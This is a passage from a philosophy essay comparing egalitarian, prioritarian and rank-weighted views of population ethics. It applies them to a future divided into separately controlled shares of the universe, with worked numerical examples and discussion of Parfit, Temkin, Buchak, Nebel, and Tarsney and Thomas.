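Tarsney and Thomas describe two ways to write such a view as a formula. Where I(X) is some measure of the inequality in population X, the totalist and averagist versions are

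V(X) = (total welfare of X) − (size of X) × I(X), and

V(X) = (average welfare of X) − I(X).

The first is the second multiplied by the number of people, so the two versions agree whenever the populations are equally large. For the totalist version, Tarsney and Thomas use a measure based on the mean absolute difference:

MD(X) = the sum, over all welfare levels v and w, of X(v) × X(w) × |v − w|, divided by (size of X)².

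MD(X) is the average gap between two people picked at random from X, where the same person may be picked twice. The inequality measure I(X) is α × MD(X), where α is a constant between 0 and 1/2 that sets how much equality matters.

In the example, the chance of picking one person from A and one from B is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0198, and the gap between them is 80. Every other pair has a gap of zero. The mean absolute difference is therefore 0.0198 × 80 = 1.584, and with 100 billion people the penalty is 158.4 billion × α. If α is 0.4, the penalty is 63.4 billion and the value of the whole outcome is 1,016.6 billion.

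There is no inequality within either share, so neither would incur a penalty on its own. The loss comes only from the inequality between them, so neither party could discover it by examining its own share. The next table shows how this affects the value A adds, in billions of units, with α still at 0.4.

| What share B contains | Mean absolute difference | Penalty | What A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
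| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 99 billion people at 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 99 billion people at 50 | 0.792 | 31.7 | 58.3 |
| 99 billion people at 10 | 1.584 | 63.4 | 26.6 |
| 99 billion people at −50 | 2.772 | 110.9 | −20.9 |

In the last row, the existence of a billion people with excellent lives makes the outcome worse, because they are so much better off than their miserable neighbours.

The relative sizes of the two populations also matter. If a fraction s of all people live in A and the gap between the shares is d, the mean absolute difference is 2 × s × (1 − s) × d, which is largest when s is one half. With 50 billion people in each share and the levels still at 90 and 10, the mean absolute difference is 40 and the penalty is 4,000 billion × α. That is about 25 times the penalty when the same number of people are divided 1 to 99. An egalitarian of this kind would object far more to two large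 societies at different levels than to a small elite beside a vast, poorer population.

An averagist can compare two plans for A that create equally many people without knowing anything about B, but a relative egalitarian can't. Suppose A's billion people could either all live at 50, or live half at 20 and half at 90. The unequal plan has 5 billion more units of welfare, but if A is alone, its inequality penalty is 14 billion, so the equal plan is better, at 50 billion against 41 billion. If B has 99 billion people at 10, the equal plan adds 18.3 billion and the unequal one 19.2 billion, so the ranking reverses. This happens because the penalty depends on the mean difference in welfare across every pair of people in both shares. Only one pair in ten thousand lies wholly within A, so inequality among A's own people has almost no effect on the result.

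It seems odd that egalitarians should care less about equality at home because they have a large, poor neighbour. Schmidt (2024), in *Egalitarianism across Generations*, raises a similar problem about time. If enough earlier generations were poor, the gaps between them and us could far outweigh the gaps among people alive today. Schmidt adds that most measures of inequality have this result, though one could devise some that avoid it.

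### What an egalitarian would ask for

There are three ways to narrow the gap: raising B, moving resources from A to B, and lowering A.

Raising everyone in B by one unit adds 99 billion to total welfare and, with α at 0.4, reduces the penalty by 0.8 billion, so the egalitarian values this change only slightly more than a totalist does. They disagree much more about A, where raising everyone by one unit adds 1 billion to the total but increases the penalty by 0.8 billion. The egalitarian counts that as a gain of only 0.2 billion. A unit of welfare is therefore worth nearly five times as much to this egalitarian when it goes to someone in B than to someone in A.

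The egalitarian would therefore support moving resources from A to B as long as B's people gained at least 21% of the welfare that A's people lost. If nothing were lost on the way, the best transfer would leave everyone at 10.8. A totalist would support a transfer only if B's people gained more than A's people lost.

But sending resources to B may not narrow the gap. B's owners might use them to create another billion people at 10, which would leave the gap at 80 and the penalty almost unchanged. An egalitarian in charge of A would therefore want B to spend the gift on improving the lives of its existing people, and could make that a condition. The totalists in B might well refuse if they could produce more welfare by creating new people.

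### The levelling-down objection

The remaining way to close the gap is to lower everyone in A to 10 and leave B as it is. This would benefit nobody. Parfit calls the argument based on such cases the Levelling Down Objection, and it runs as follows:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes an outcome better in one respect, however this comes about.
2. Lowering everyone in A to 10 would remove the inequality.
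3. So if inequality is bad in itself, lowering A would make the outcome better in one respect.
4. But nothing can make an outcome better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
5. Therefore inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit argues that people who regret natural inequalities must think it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even if this did not help those already blind.

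Egalitarians can easily deny that levelling down makes things better overall. Lowering A to 10 would take 80 billion units from its people and remove a penalty of 158.4 billion × α, so it improves the outcome only if α is greater than 80 ÷ 158.4, or about 0.505. If α is below 1/2, levelling down can't improve the outcome in any population. When one person loses a unit, that person's gap with each other person shrinks by at most one unit. The formula counts each pair twice and averages over the population, so the penalty falls by less than 2α, which is less than the unit lost. Tarsney and Thomas keep α below 1/2 because a greater weight would let an improvement in one person's life make the outcome worse.

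With α at 0.4, lowering A costs its people 80 billion in welfare, but the egalitarian counts the closing of the gap as a gain of 63.4 billion, so the result is worse overall by only 16.6 billion. The egalitarian would not ruin A to make it equal to B, but would give up much less than a totalist would to prevent its ruin.

Parfit calls egalitarians "Moderates" if they think levelling down is never better overall, and "Strong Egalitarians" if they think it sometimes is. He defends the Moderates against the charge that their view is trivial. They can still prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, although the unequal outcome has far more welfare. But Moderates who measure inequality by the mean absolute difference can't hold this preference. The unequal outcome has an average of 135 and a mean absolute difference of 65, so it is worse only if α is above 0.538, which the ban on levelling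 down excludes.

A Moderate who wants to give equality more weight needs a different measure. Tarsney and Thomas offer one for the averagist version, in which the value of a population is the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would give the same average of g(w). The function g increases with welfare w, but more slowly as w rises. If g(w) is −1/w², for instance, a population with half at 70 and half at 200 is only as good as one with everyone at about 93. Because g always increases, levelling down is never an improvement. But among populations of the same size, this view ranks outcomes exactly as a prioritarian using the same g would, so it is doubtful how much the gap itself matters on this view.

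None of this answers premise 4, that levelling down is not better in any respect. Some egalitarians reply that only the overall verdict matters. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply, because a theory's reasons for calling an outcome better can also be implausible. Someone who thought that blinding people was good in one respect would be making a surprising claim, even if they thought it was bad overall.

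In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin therefore attacks premise 4, which he calls the Slogan, and argues that much of the objection's force comes from it. In his example, the worst murderers fare better in the afterlife than the kindest saints. Temkin thinks this is worse in one respect than an afterlife in which both groups get what they deserve, even if it is worse for nobody. If he is right, an outcome can be bad in a way that is not bad for anyone, and inequality might be bad in this way too.

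The economist and philosopher John Broome answers that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin replies that the saints might know nothing of the murderers, or might be glad for them. He also imagines an afterlife with no saints, in which the murderers fare better than even saints would deserve, and this injustice seems to harm no one. Broome denies that there is any injustice here, since he thinks desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another. But that would mean no punishment is too harsh as long as everyone's punishments are in the right proportions, which Temkin reasonably finds hard to accept.

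His other counterexample, which he takes from Parfit, bears more closely on a divided future. A generation can use up resources and have children now, or conserve them and later have different children who will be much better off. If it uses them up, its children can't complain, because they would otherwise never have existed, and nobody else is worse off. Yet most people think this is the worse choice. The parties to a settlement make choices of this kind all the time, because each plan for a share brings different people into existence. If B's owners create 99 billion people at 10 when they could have created other people at 90, then under the Slogan, nobody has any ground for calling that worse.

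*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends premise 4 against Temkin. It argues that we can explain the value of freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue by what is good for people, but can't do the same for equality of outcome. Even if Temkin is right about desert, his argument shows only that some things may be bad without being bad for anyone, not that inequality is one of them. One can believe that murderers should not flourish and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Temkin regards this as simply denying what egalitarians believe. He accepts that a world where only some are blind is worse in one respect than a world where all are, but adds that "Equality is not all that matters." Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive, which seems right. Some parties to a settlement could reasonably hold the egalitarian view while others, just as reasonably, find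 it baffling.

Schmidt gives a version that is harder for egalitarians to accept. In his example, making the worse-off half of people alive today even worse off would bring them closer to poor past generations. The same can happen if we add a share C, with 1 billion people at 50, to A and B, and suppose that nobody can help the people in B. Lowering C to 10 would widen its gap with A but narrow its gap with B, which has 99 times as many people. With α at 0.4, the penalty falls by 31 billion while C's people lose 40 billion. The egalitarian would count most of their loss as offset by the smaller penalty, although they have fallen further behind the people in A, the only ones who might have helped them. As Schmidt says of his own case, this doesn't seem a very egalitarian thing to recommend.

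### Equal resources and unequal lives

Giving every party the same resources would not necessarily satisfy egalitarians, because Parfit's principle concerns how well off people are, not what they own. Shares A and B could have started with the same number of stars. A's owners might have used theirs to give 1 billion people lives at 90, and B's owners to support as many people as possible at 10. The parties would then have equal resources, but each person in A would have 99 times the resources of each person in B. Dividing resources in proportion to population would correct this, but it would also reward any party that increased its numbers.

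B's owners might say that they chose this outcome, and many egalitarians don't object to inequalities that people choose. Parfit describes how one might reach this position. If resources fall on some people like manna, their advantage is a matter of luck. The same seems true of people who work as hard as others but on better soil, and perhaps of those who produce more because they were born with greater talents. Some would add people who are better off because they happen to enjoy hard work. Most egalitarians don't extend this reasoning to inequalities that result from choice, though Parfit notes that one could also treat a tendency to make poor choices as bad luck.

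A distant galaxy is very much like manna, so the first step supports an equal initial division. But the appeal to choice does less to justify the later gap between A and B. Temkin objects to people being worse off through no fault or choice of their own, and the 99 billion people in B never chose how their share would be used. B's founders decided that, perhaps long before most of those people were born. An egalitarian who exempts chosen inequalities can therefore still object to nearly the whole gap.

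Egalitarians could instead care only about inequality in resources. They would then have no reason to blind the sighted. But Parfit points out that they would still have to welcome, in one respect, a disaster that destroyed the extra resources of the better off and helped nobody. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that egalitarians could explain why only resources should count. If it is bad in itself that some people have less land than others through bad luck, it is hard to see why it isn't also bad that some people are blind.

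### When the number of people changes

Arrhenius (2013) observes in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* that people usually test their beliefs about inequality on populations of equal size, and that economists developed the standard measures on the same basis. This leaves open much about how to compare populations of different sizes. Tarsney and Thomas, citing a 2020 thesis by Kacper Kowalczyk, note that two-factor views agree with rank-weighted ones when the number of people is fixed but can disagree when it varies. The totalist and averagist versions of the two-factor view can also disagree with each other. With α at 0.4, B's existence raises the value of the future from 90 billion to 1,016.6 billion on the totalist version, but lowers it from 90 to about 10.2 on the averagist one.

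*Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* compares a perfectly equal population with the same population plus an extra group whose lives are worth living but less good. Suppose 99 billion people live at 90 and another party wants to create 1 billion people at 10. Even on the totalist version, this makes the outcome worse, because the new lives add 10 billion units of welfare but bring an inequality penalty of 63.4 billion. The newcomers would need to live at about 40 to avoid making the outcome worse. Egalitarians of this kind could therefore object to a small new share full of mildly happy people, even though it took nothing from anyone.

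Difficulties also arise when the population stays the same but fewer people are badly off. Mosquera gives an intuitive argument for reducing the number of deprived people, based on the badness of being worse off than others through no fault of one's own, and then draws a paradoxical conclusion. Such an argument can go wrong when inequality is measured by the mean absolute difference. If 100 billion people all live at 10, lifting 1 billion of them to 90 creates inequality. Inequality grows until half the people have moved up, then falls. With α at 0.4, lifting the first billion people is worth 16.6 billion units and lifting the last billion is worth 143.4 billion, though each group gains 80 billion.

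In *Inequality* (1993), Temkin instead proposed adding up the gaps between all pairs of people without averaging them. He argued that if it is bad that one person is worse off than another, two such cases are worse. *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality* (Gustafsson 2020) shows that this leaves equality with almost no weight in a large population. Suppose one person is at 2 and everyone else is at 1. Lowering that person to 1 reduces total welfare by one unit but removes a gap with every other person. To avoid calling this an improvement, we have to give each gap less weight as the population grows, and that weight approaches zero. In our example, each person in A is better off than 99 billion others, so a unit of inequality could count for no more than one 99-billionth of a unit of welfare.

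The mean absolute difference avoids this problem because it averages the gaps. But the totalist version then multiplies the result by the number of people. If half of 320 billion people lived at 90 and half at 89, the penalty would be 160 billion × α, slightly more than for A and B. Small gaps in a large enough population are then worse, as regards inequality, than extreme gaps in a smaller one, which Temkin calls the Repellant Conclusion. The averagist version doesn't imply this, but egalitarians who adopt that version have to accept averagism's other problems with population size.

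Arrhenius has proposed another view, which Gustafsson discusses under the name "positive egalitarianism", that inequality between two people is bad and equality between two people is good. This view could avoid the Repellant Conclusion, because a large population with two levels contains many equal pairs. It could also make the original division of 1 billion and 99 billion look much better. That division has about fifty equal pairs, nearly all of them inside B, for every unequal pair, so even a small value for each equal pair could outweigh the gap between the shares.

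But if equal pairs are good, creating people who are equal to each other is good in that respect. *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* considers two resulting objections, that the view seems to favour creating people whose lives are equally horrible, and that it seems to rank a huge, equal population with low welfare above a smaller, equal one with very high welfare. Defenders of the view might limit the total value equality can contribute, or let the value of an equal pair depend on how well off the two people are. Gustafsson adds that simply summing the value of equal pairs makes the levelling-down problem worse, because lowering the better off creates equal pairs as well as removing unequal ones.

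In a settlement, positive egalitarians would also, unusually, value a second galaxy more than the first, unless they limited or averaged the value of equal pairs. This is because doubling the number of people in an equal share roughly quadruples the number of equal pairs.

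## Rank-weighted views, and why giving priority to the worse off is different

Someone could prefer to help the 99 billion people at welfare 10 in share B rather than the billion at 90 in share A without caring about equality. They might be a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, or hold a rank-weighted view, on which a benefit counts for more the lower its recipient's welfare ranks relative to other people's. Within one society these views often favour the same policies, so they are easy to confuse. In a divided future the difference matters a great deal, because of the two only prioritarianism is separable.

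### Priority without comparison

Prioritarianism is an additive view whose function f rises with welfare, but more slowly the higher welfare is. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim describe the rule as summing "concavely transformed well-being".

Let f(w) be the square root of w, which works as long as nobody is below zero. A small benefit to someone at level w is then worth about 1 ÷ (2√w) times its size. This factor is 0.158 at level 10 and 0.053 at level 90, so the same benefit counts three times as much at level 10.

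Parfit compares giving priority to the worse off with breathing at high altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian gives extra weight to a person at 10 because 10 is low, and would do so if that person were the only one alive. Egalitarians have to explain why it is bad to be worse off than strangers in some distant place, but prioritarians don't, because they make no such comparison.

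With this choice of f, share A is worth 1 billion × √90, or about 9.5 billion, whatever B contains. The prioritarian still cares strongly about B, and would support a small transfer from A to B as long as B's people gained at least a third of the welfare that A's people lost. For the egalitarian with α at 0.4, that threshold was 21%, and it would have been 43% if the two populations had been equally large. For the prioritarian it is a third in both cases, because the value of a change in one share doesn't depend on what the other contains.

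### Counting people in order

Rank-discounted utilitarianism is the best-developed rank-weighted view for populations of different sizes. Line everyone up from worst off to best off, and let X₁ be the welfare of the worst off, X₂ that of the next, and so on. In the simplified form that Tarsney and Thomas use, the value of the population is

V(X) = β × X₁ + β² × X₂ + β³ × X₃ + …,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The full version comes from Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*. It replaces each Xₖ with u(Xₖ) − u(c), where u is a continuous, increasing function and c is a critical-level parameter of zero or more.

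Asheim and Zuber wanted a way to evaluate climate policy without discounting people merely because they live later. They describe a world of equally well-off generations in which the present one could make a sacrifice that gives every later generation the same benefit. Utilitarians approve the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, however small the benefit to each. People who give absolute priority to the worst off never approve it. Rank discounting gives an intermediate answer. The calculations here and below use β = 0.9 and are invented illustrations, not taken from Asheim and Zuber. If one person gives up a unit, that person becomes the worst off and the loss counts for 0.9. The weights of everyone else add up to at most 8.1, so the sacrifice is worthwhile only if each of the others gains more than a ninth of a unit and there are enough of them.

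Asheim and Zuber prove that only views of this form satisfy a set of seven axioms. Four of the axioms are more distinctive than the other three, which resemble conditions in the theorem of Blackorby and colleagues: the ranking is complete and consistent, it has no sudden jumps, and raising people's welfare is an improvement whoever they are.

- Independence of the worst off: we can ignore a person who exists in both outcomes and is the worst off in both.
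- Independence of the best off: we can ignore a person who exists in both outcomes and is the best off in both, if the outcomes contain equally many people.
- Existence of a critical level: there is a level c such that adding a person at c makes no difference, provided nobody else is above c.
- Egalitarian equivalence: if one population is better than another, there is some welfare level at which equal populations, including arbitrarily large ones, fall between the two.

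The first two axioms replace the stronger condition that we can ignore anyone a choice doesn't affect. Together with the basic axioms, they imply that value is a sum in which each rank has its own function of welfare. Adding someone at the bottom moves everyone else up one rank without changing how outcomes compare, so each rank's function must be a fixed multiple, β, of the one before. The last axiom requires β to be less than 1, since otherwise enough lives at a single level could outweigh anything.

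This limit on numbers lets the view avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. With β at 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 9, so a population of any size at welfare 1 is worth less than 9, while one person at 90 is worth 81. The view also avoids what Arrhenius calls the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives is worse. Unlike averagism, rank discounting never counts adding a life below zero as an improvement.

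The parameter c works as an ordinary critical level only while nobody is above it. A newcomer reduces the weight of everyone better off, so a new life is neutral at a welfare level between c and that of the best off. With c at zero and five people at 90, a sixth person needs a welfare of about 37 to avoid making things worse. With 20 people at 90, a newcomer needs 79. The view therefore violates the Mere Addition Principle. Asheim and Zuber accept this, pointing out that adding people at low levels may increase inequality, which is a common objection to the principle.

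### Two shares in one line

Let share A hold five people at 90 and share B hold 20 people at 10. The populations have to be tiny because 0.9 is a steep discount. Alone, A is worth about 332. Adding B moves A's people from ranks 1–5 to ranks 21–25, and the two shares together are worth about 119, of which A's people contribute about 40. The next table varies what B contains.

| What share B contains | Value with A | Value without A | What A adds | Gain from one more unit for everyone in A |
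|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 331.7 | 0 | 331.7 | 3.69 |
| 20 people at 10 | 119.4 | 79.1 | 40.3 | 0.45 |
| 20 people at −10 | −38.7 | −79.1 | 40.3 | 0.45 |
| 100 people at 10 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 20 people at 95 | 775.2 | 751.1 | 24.1 | 3.69 |

A adds 40.3 whether B's people are mildly happy or suffering. The egalitarian described earlier would treat those cases very differently, because the gap is wider when B's people are suffering. A rank discounter cares how many people are worse off than A's people, but not how much worse off they are.

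When B's 20 people are at 10, giving each of them one more unit adds 7.9, while giving each person in A one more unit adds 0.45. Per person, a unit in B is therefore worth about 4.4 times as much as a unit in A. If B had 100 people at 10, a unit there would be worth about 4,600 times as much. For a prioritarian, the ratio stays at three however many people B has.

The last row shows that if B's people are better off than A's, A's people stay at the bottom of the order and keep the weights they would have had alone. Only worse-off neighbours reduce those weights. But A's existence adds much less value than it would in an empty universe, because its five people push B's 20 people up the order and reduce their weights by 41%. Better-off neighbours therefore raise the standard that additional people in A have to meet, without changing the importance of the people already there.

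How far this disturbs the planning of A depends on where B's people fall. If they are all worse off than anyone in A would be under any plan, the value of the whole is

V(A and B together) = V(B) + βⁿ × V(A),

where n is the number of people in B. A's owners can then rank their plans as though B did not exist, though much less depends on the choice. If B's people are all better off, A's owners can still ignore them when comparing plans of equal size. The ranking of such plans can change if B's people fall in the middle. Suppose A will hold two people, either both at 30 or one at 20 and the other at 50. Alone, the unequal plan is better, at 58.5 against 51.3. With 20 neighbours at 35, the equal plan is better, at 275 against 272, because the person at 50 is now behind the neighbours in the order and counts for little.

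An averagist with worse-off neighbours could raise the average by filling more galaxies with happy people, but this does not work for a rank discounter. With 20 people at 10 in B, even an unlimited number of people at 90 in A would bring the total value only to 178. Raising B's people to 90 would bring it to 752 without adding anyone to A. A rank discounter therefore has little reason to compete for territory, but strong reason to bargain over how well people live in others' territory.

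That bargaining could be aimed at ugly outcomes. Suppose A holds its five people at 90, and B's owners will create either 20 people at 10 or a single person at −50. The rank discounter prefers the single miserable life, because total value is 254 with that life and 119 with the 20 people. Rank discounting therefore implies the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion, even though it avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

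### Steeper and flatter weights

As β approaches 1, the weights become nearly equal and the view approaches a critical-level or prioritarian one, depending on u. As β approaches 0, all the weight goes to the worst off. Maximin, the simplest view of that kind, ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person alone. On maximin, A and B together have a value of 10 however well A's people live, as long as none falls below 10. A neighbour who created one life at −50, anywhere in the cosmos, would reduce the value of the whole outcome to −50.

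Leximin refines this by breaking ties: if the worst off are equally badly off in two outcomes, it compares the second worst off, and so on. It needs a further rule to compare populations of different sizes. In the version that Asheim and Zuber obtain as β approaches 0, one person at 11 is better than any population, however large and otherwise happy, with someone at 10 in it. They reject leximin for this reason. Blackorby and colleagues' version adds imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller population until the sizes match, and then compares. This makes the view separable, but it also makes any population of excellent lives worse than a population with one more person in which everyone is barely above the critical level.

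Weights can also level off above zero. Suppose the weight of the k-th person is 0.1 + 0.9ᵏ. A's five people are then worth 377 alone, 85 when ranked after the 20 people in B, and never less than 45, however many people are worse off than they are. Tarsney and Thomas call this bounded rank discounting, and in a very large population it comes close to totalism. It limits how far people elsewhere can reduce A's value, but it also lets total value grow without limit as people with positive welfare are added, so the Repugnant Conclusion returns.

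### Choosing without knowing who you will be

These formulas do not explain why a person's rank should matter. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues for a related view, which she calls relative prioritarianism. The view applies to a fixed number of people and works with proportions. A benefit that only the best-off fraction p of people enjoy is weighted by I(p), which rises from 0 to 1 and is smaller than p in between. One of her examples is I(p) = p². With this weighting, in the original case of 1 billion people at 90 and 99 billion at 10, the 10 units that everyone has count in full. The other 80 units go only to the top 1% and are weighted by 0.01², or 0.0001. The value is 10.008, compared with a simple average of 10.8.

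Her argument uses the veil of ignorance, behind which people judge social arrangements as though they did not know which position they would occupy. Harsanyi held that a rational person would assign an equal chance to being each member of society and choose the arrangement with the highest expected welfare, which leads to average utilitarianism. The philosopher John Rawls held that such a person could not assign chances at all and should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, which is the maximin rule.

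Buchak accepts Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances but rejects his rule for choosing. She thinks a rational person may give less weight to benefits that arrive only if things go well. Her example is someone with a dull, secure job worth 4 who could join a risky start-up with an expected value of 4.01. If this person gives a probability p of doing better a weight of only p², the start-up is worth only 3.1 to them, and staying is rational.

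Since people reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk, Buchak must say which attitude applies behind the veil. She considers an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would do little good and no harm. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but if you don't know what your acquaintance would choose, you should apply ice. Buchak concludes that we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude when choosing for strangers, and that the same attitude should govern the choice among societies. Choosing this way gives extra weight to the worse off but falls short of maximin, because people in better positions can also ask why they didn't get more, even if they are owed less of a justification.

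She assumes without argument that people behind the veil can compare everyone's welfare and should treat each position as equally likely. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* raises a different problem, which appears when a policy's results are uncertain, as they would be for anyone dividing up galaxies. Nebel gives the worse off of two people a weight of three quarters and the better off one quarter, and uses the same weights for the worse and better outcomes of a gamble. The options below depend on a coin toss, and each pair gives the welfare of two people, Cat and Dan.

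| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20, 20 | 50, 10 |
| D | 20, 15 | 60, 20 |
| E | 10, 20 | 50, 20 |
| F | 46, 10 | 10, 46 |

One method is to value each outcome by rank and then allow for risk. Policy C is worth 20 in either outcome. D is worth 16.25 in one and 30 in the other, which comes to 19.7 after allowing for risk, so C comes out ahead on this method. Yet Cat and Dan would both prefer D, which gives each better prospects.

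Another method reverses the steps, valuing each person's prospects first and then weighting them by rank. E then scores 20 and D scores 19.7, but D produces a better distribution than E however the coin lands.

Nebel argues that someone behind the veil would use neither method. Such a person faces four equally likely possibilities: being Cat or Dan, with heads or tails. Weighting all four together gives F a value of 19, and C and E only 17.5. Ranking F above C and E combines the faults of the other two methods, because C has a better outcome than F whichever way the coin lands, and both Cat and Dan would prefer E to F.

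He traces the trouble to the failure of separability. Suppose A holds two people, either both at 32 or at 16 and 64, and a coin toss will put both of B's people at 32 or both at 80. With weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from worst off to best off, equality in A is better if B's people are at 32 (by 32 to 27), and inequality is better if they are at 80 (by 47 to 44). A rank-weighter would therefore want A to be equal when B does badly and unequal when B does well, and would call the reverse arrangement worse however the coin landed. But each of the four people faces the same odds under both arrangements. Someone with this view could spend resources on making A's distribution depend on B's coin toss without improving anyone's prospects.

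This reasoning seriously weakens the argument from the veil, because Buchak wants policies that we can justify to each person, and it is hard to justify a policy that everyone has reason to reject. It does not refute rank weighting, as Nebel acknowledges. It also gives no special reason to prefer standard egalitarian views, or any other view that makes the ranking depend on unaffected people, because it applies to them too.

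### The Snobbish Conclusion

Tarsney and Thomas object more directly to geometric rank discounting, the version in which weights shrink by the factor β at each step. They show that, with some background populations, adding one person just below the highest existing welfare level makes the outcome so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion.

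Suppose 100 people live at welfare 100, and again let β be 0.9. The population's value is just under 900. If one person is added at 99, that person is the worst off and gets the largest weight, while everyone else's weight falls by a tenth. The newcomer contributes 89.1, but the others lose 90, for a net loss of 0.9. People added at 1,000 rank last, where the weights are so small that an unlimited number of them would add only about 0.2.

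Benefits to existing people can lead to similar results. In another of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, a large group of people live at 100. Two other people could both live at 99, or one could live at 98 and the other at 1,000. With β at 0.9, the first option is better once the large group has at least 86 members, so one unit for the worse off of the two then outweighs 901 units for the other.

Tarsney and Thomas say this "seems crazy to us." They could understand someone who thought that creating people is always bad, or who objected to a newcomer because they lower the average or increase inequality. But a rank discounter would welcome the same person at 99 if everyone else were at 98, so the addition is bad only because many people happen to be slightly better off.

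In a settlement, a party with 100 people at 100 in its own share would want its neighbours to create nobody below that level. It would give something up to prevent an excellent life at 99, and a galaxy full of lives at 1,000 would not compensate it for that life. But the loss in this case is small. Even an unlimited number of neighbours at 99 would reduce the total only from 900 to 891, which is no worse than lowering everyone in the party's own share by one unit. An unlimited number at 10 would reduce it to 90. The party would therefore demand most urgently a high minimum standard of living in every other share, and the neighbours could offer very little in place of it.

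### What defenders can say

Defenders could answer that a β of 0.9 is far too steep a discount for a large world. Suppose β is only one part in 100 billion below 1. The original share A, with its billion people at 90, is then worth about 90 billion alone and 33 billion beside the 99 billion people in B. But if B had ten times as many people, A would be worth only about 4.5 million. With a gentler discount, it takes more neighbours for the problem to appear, but a future spread over many galaxies might easily have that many.

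They could also adopt weights that level off above zero. Lives at 1,000 would then always add a substantial amount of value, and the Snobbish Conclusion would disappear. This seems the better fix, but it loses the ability to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion that made rank discounting attractive to Asheim and Zuber.

Weights that depend on proportions, like Buchak's, don't shrink merely because the population doubles. But Buchak leaves open how her view should apply when numbers vary. If we use the same formula, the small share counts for less than it does under averagism. Adding B's 99 billion people at 10 would reduce the value of the future from 90 to 10.008, and a one-unit gain for everyone in A would count for a ten-thousandth of a unit.

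Buchak's *Relative Priority* offers a deeper defence of the weights by distinguishing how good a life is from how much it counts in an overall assessment. The strength of a chain depends on its weakest link, but no link becomes weaker because another is stronger, and we need not think that differences between links are bad in themselves. In the same way, she says, A's people lose no welfare when B's people come into existence, but their lives become a less important guide to how well things are going overall. The view also gives no support to levelling down, because every person's welfare always has some positive weight.

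Buchak also raises a problem for ordinary prioritarianism. Suppose Ann is the only person in the world, and a stranger must choose for her between welfare 200 for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 300. If the stranger values welfare levels of 100, 200 and 300 at 100, 190 and 250, the toss is worth 175 and the certain option 190. A prioritarian who values outcomes first and then allows for risk would therefore refuse the toss, even if a small bonus made it better for Ann. Concern for the worse off would then override the interests of the only person there is, which is odd. Rank weighting avoids this because a single person's welfare always gets the full weight. Prioritarians can avoid it by applying their function to Ann's expected welfare, though Buchak thinks they would still have to explain why the moral value of a benefit to her differs from its value for her.

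This is a real advantage of rank weighting, but it applies to a world with only one person. The chain analogy is harder to apply to a divided future. A chain has a weakest link because its links hold up the same load, and Buchak bases the extra weight of the worse off on a connection between their lives and the goodness of their society. She also cites Temkin's observation that a typical poor person in the United States moves us because of how she fares compared with others in her society, though she is well off by historical standards. Two shares whose inhabitants never meet may be more like two chains than one. A defender of rank weighting who says so can keep the weights within each share but gives up a single ranking of everyone in both.

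## Who has to be compared with whom

If moral comparisons stopped at a share's border, averagists, egalitarians and rank-weighters could plan their own territory as freely as totalists do. The 99 billion people at welfare 10 in share B would not lower share A's average or count as worse off than A's billion people at 90. Nobody would have a reason to ask B's owners for anything. This would make a settlement much easier, but that is no reason to believe that comparisons stop at the border. Someone who thinks inequality is bad, or a high average is good, has to explain why a border should matter.

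### Two halves of a divided world

Parfit raises this question about equality with a case he calls the Divided World. The two halves of humanity don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140.

People are better off on average in the unequal version, at 150, but one might still think it worse. The inequality can't have its usual bad effects, because the worse-off half doesn't know about the other half. Equality wouldn't create fellow feeling between them either. Anyone who prefers the equal version because of its equality must therefore think inequality is bad in itself. Two shares in distant galaxies could easily be out of contact and at different levels too.

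With the inequality penalty described earlier, the equal version is better even if α is fairly small. The mean absolute difference in the unequal version is 50, so its value per person is 150 − 50α, which is below 140 whenever α is above 0.2. Prioritarians could also prefer the equal version, but only if they give strong priority to the people at 100. If f is the square root, the unequal version is still better, at 12.1 per person against 11.8. If f(w) is −1/w, so that a small benefit counts four times as much at 100 as at 200, the equal version is better.

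Parfit thinks the natural view for telic egalitarians is that everyone who ever lives should ideally be equally well off. If it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, it is hard to see why it should matter where or when they live. On this view, it is bad that Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. An egalitarian could instead hold that inequality is bad in itself only between groups in contact. Parfit finds this coherent but implausible, because it would be a strange coincidence if inequality were bad in itself in exactly the cases where it can also have its usual bad effects.

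The restricted view also has an odd consequence for a settlement. If the gap between A and B counts only while they are in contact, the parties could remove the loss by breaking off contact. B's people would still be at 10 and nobody would have gained anything, but an egalitarian of this kind would have to call the change an improvement in one respect. This resembles levelling down, except that cutting a communication link requires a much smaller sacrifice than ruining A.

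People who want comparisons to stop at the edge of a community may really be deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality only when someone has acted unjustly in producing or maintaining it. Nobody did so in the Divided World, so deontic egalitarians have no objection to the inequality there. As Parfit notes, they also escape the levelling-down objection, because they can say that we have a reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off.

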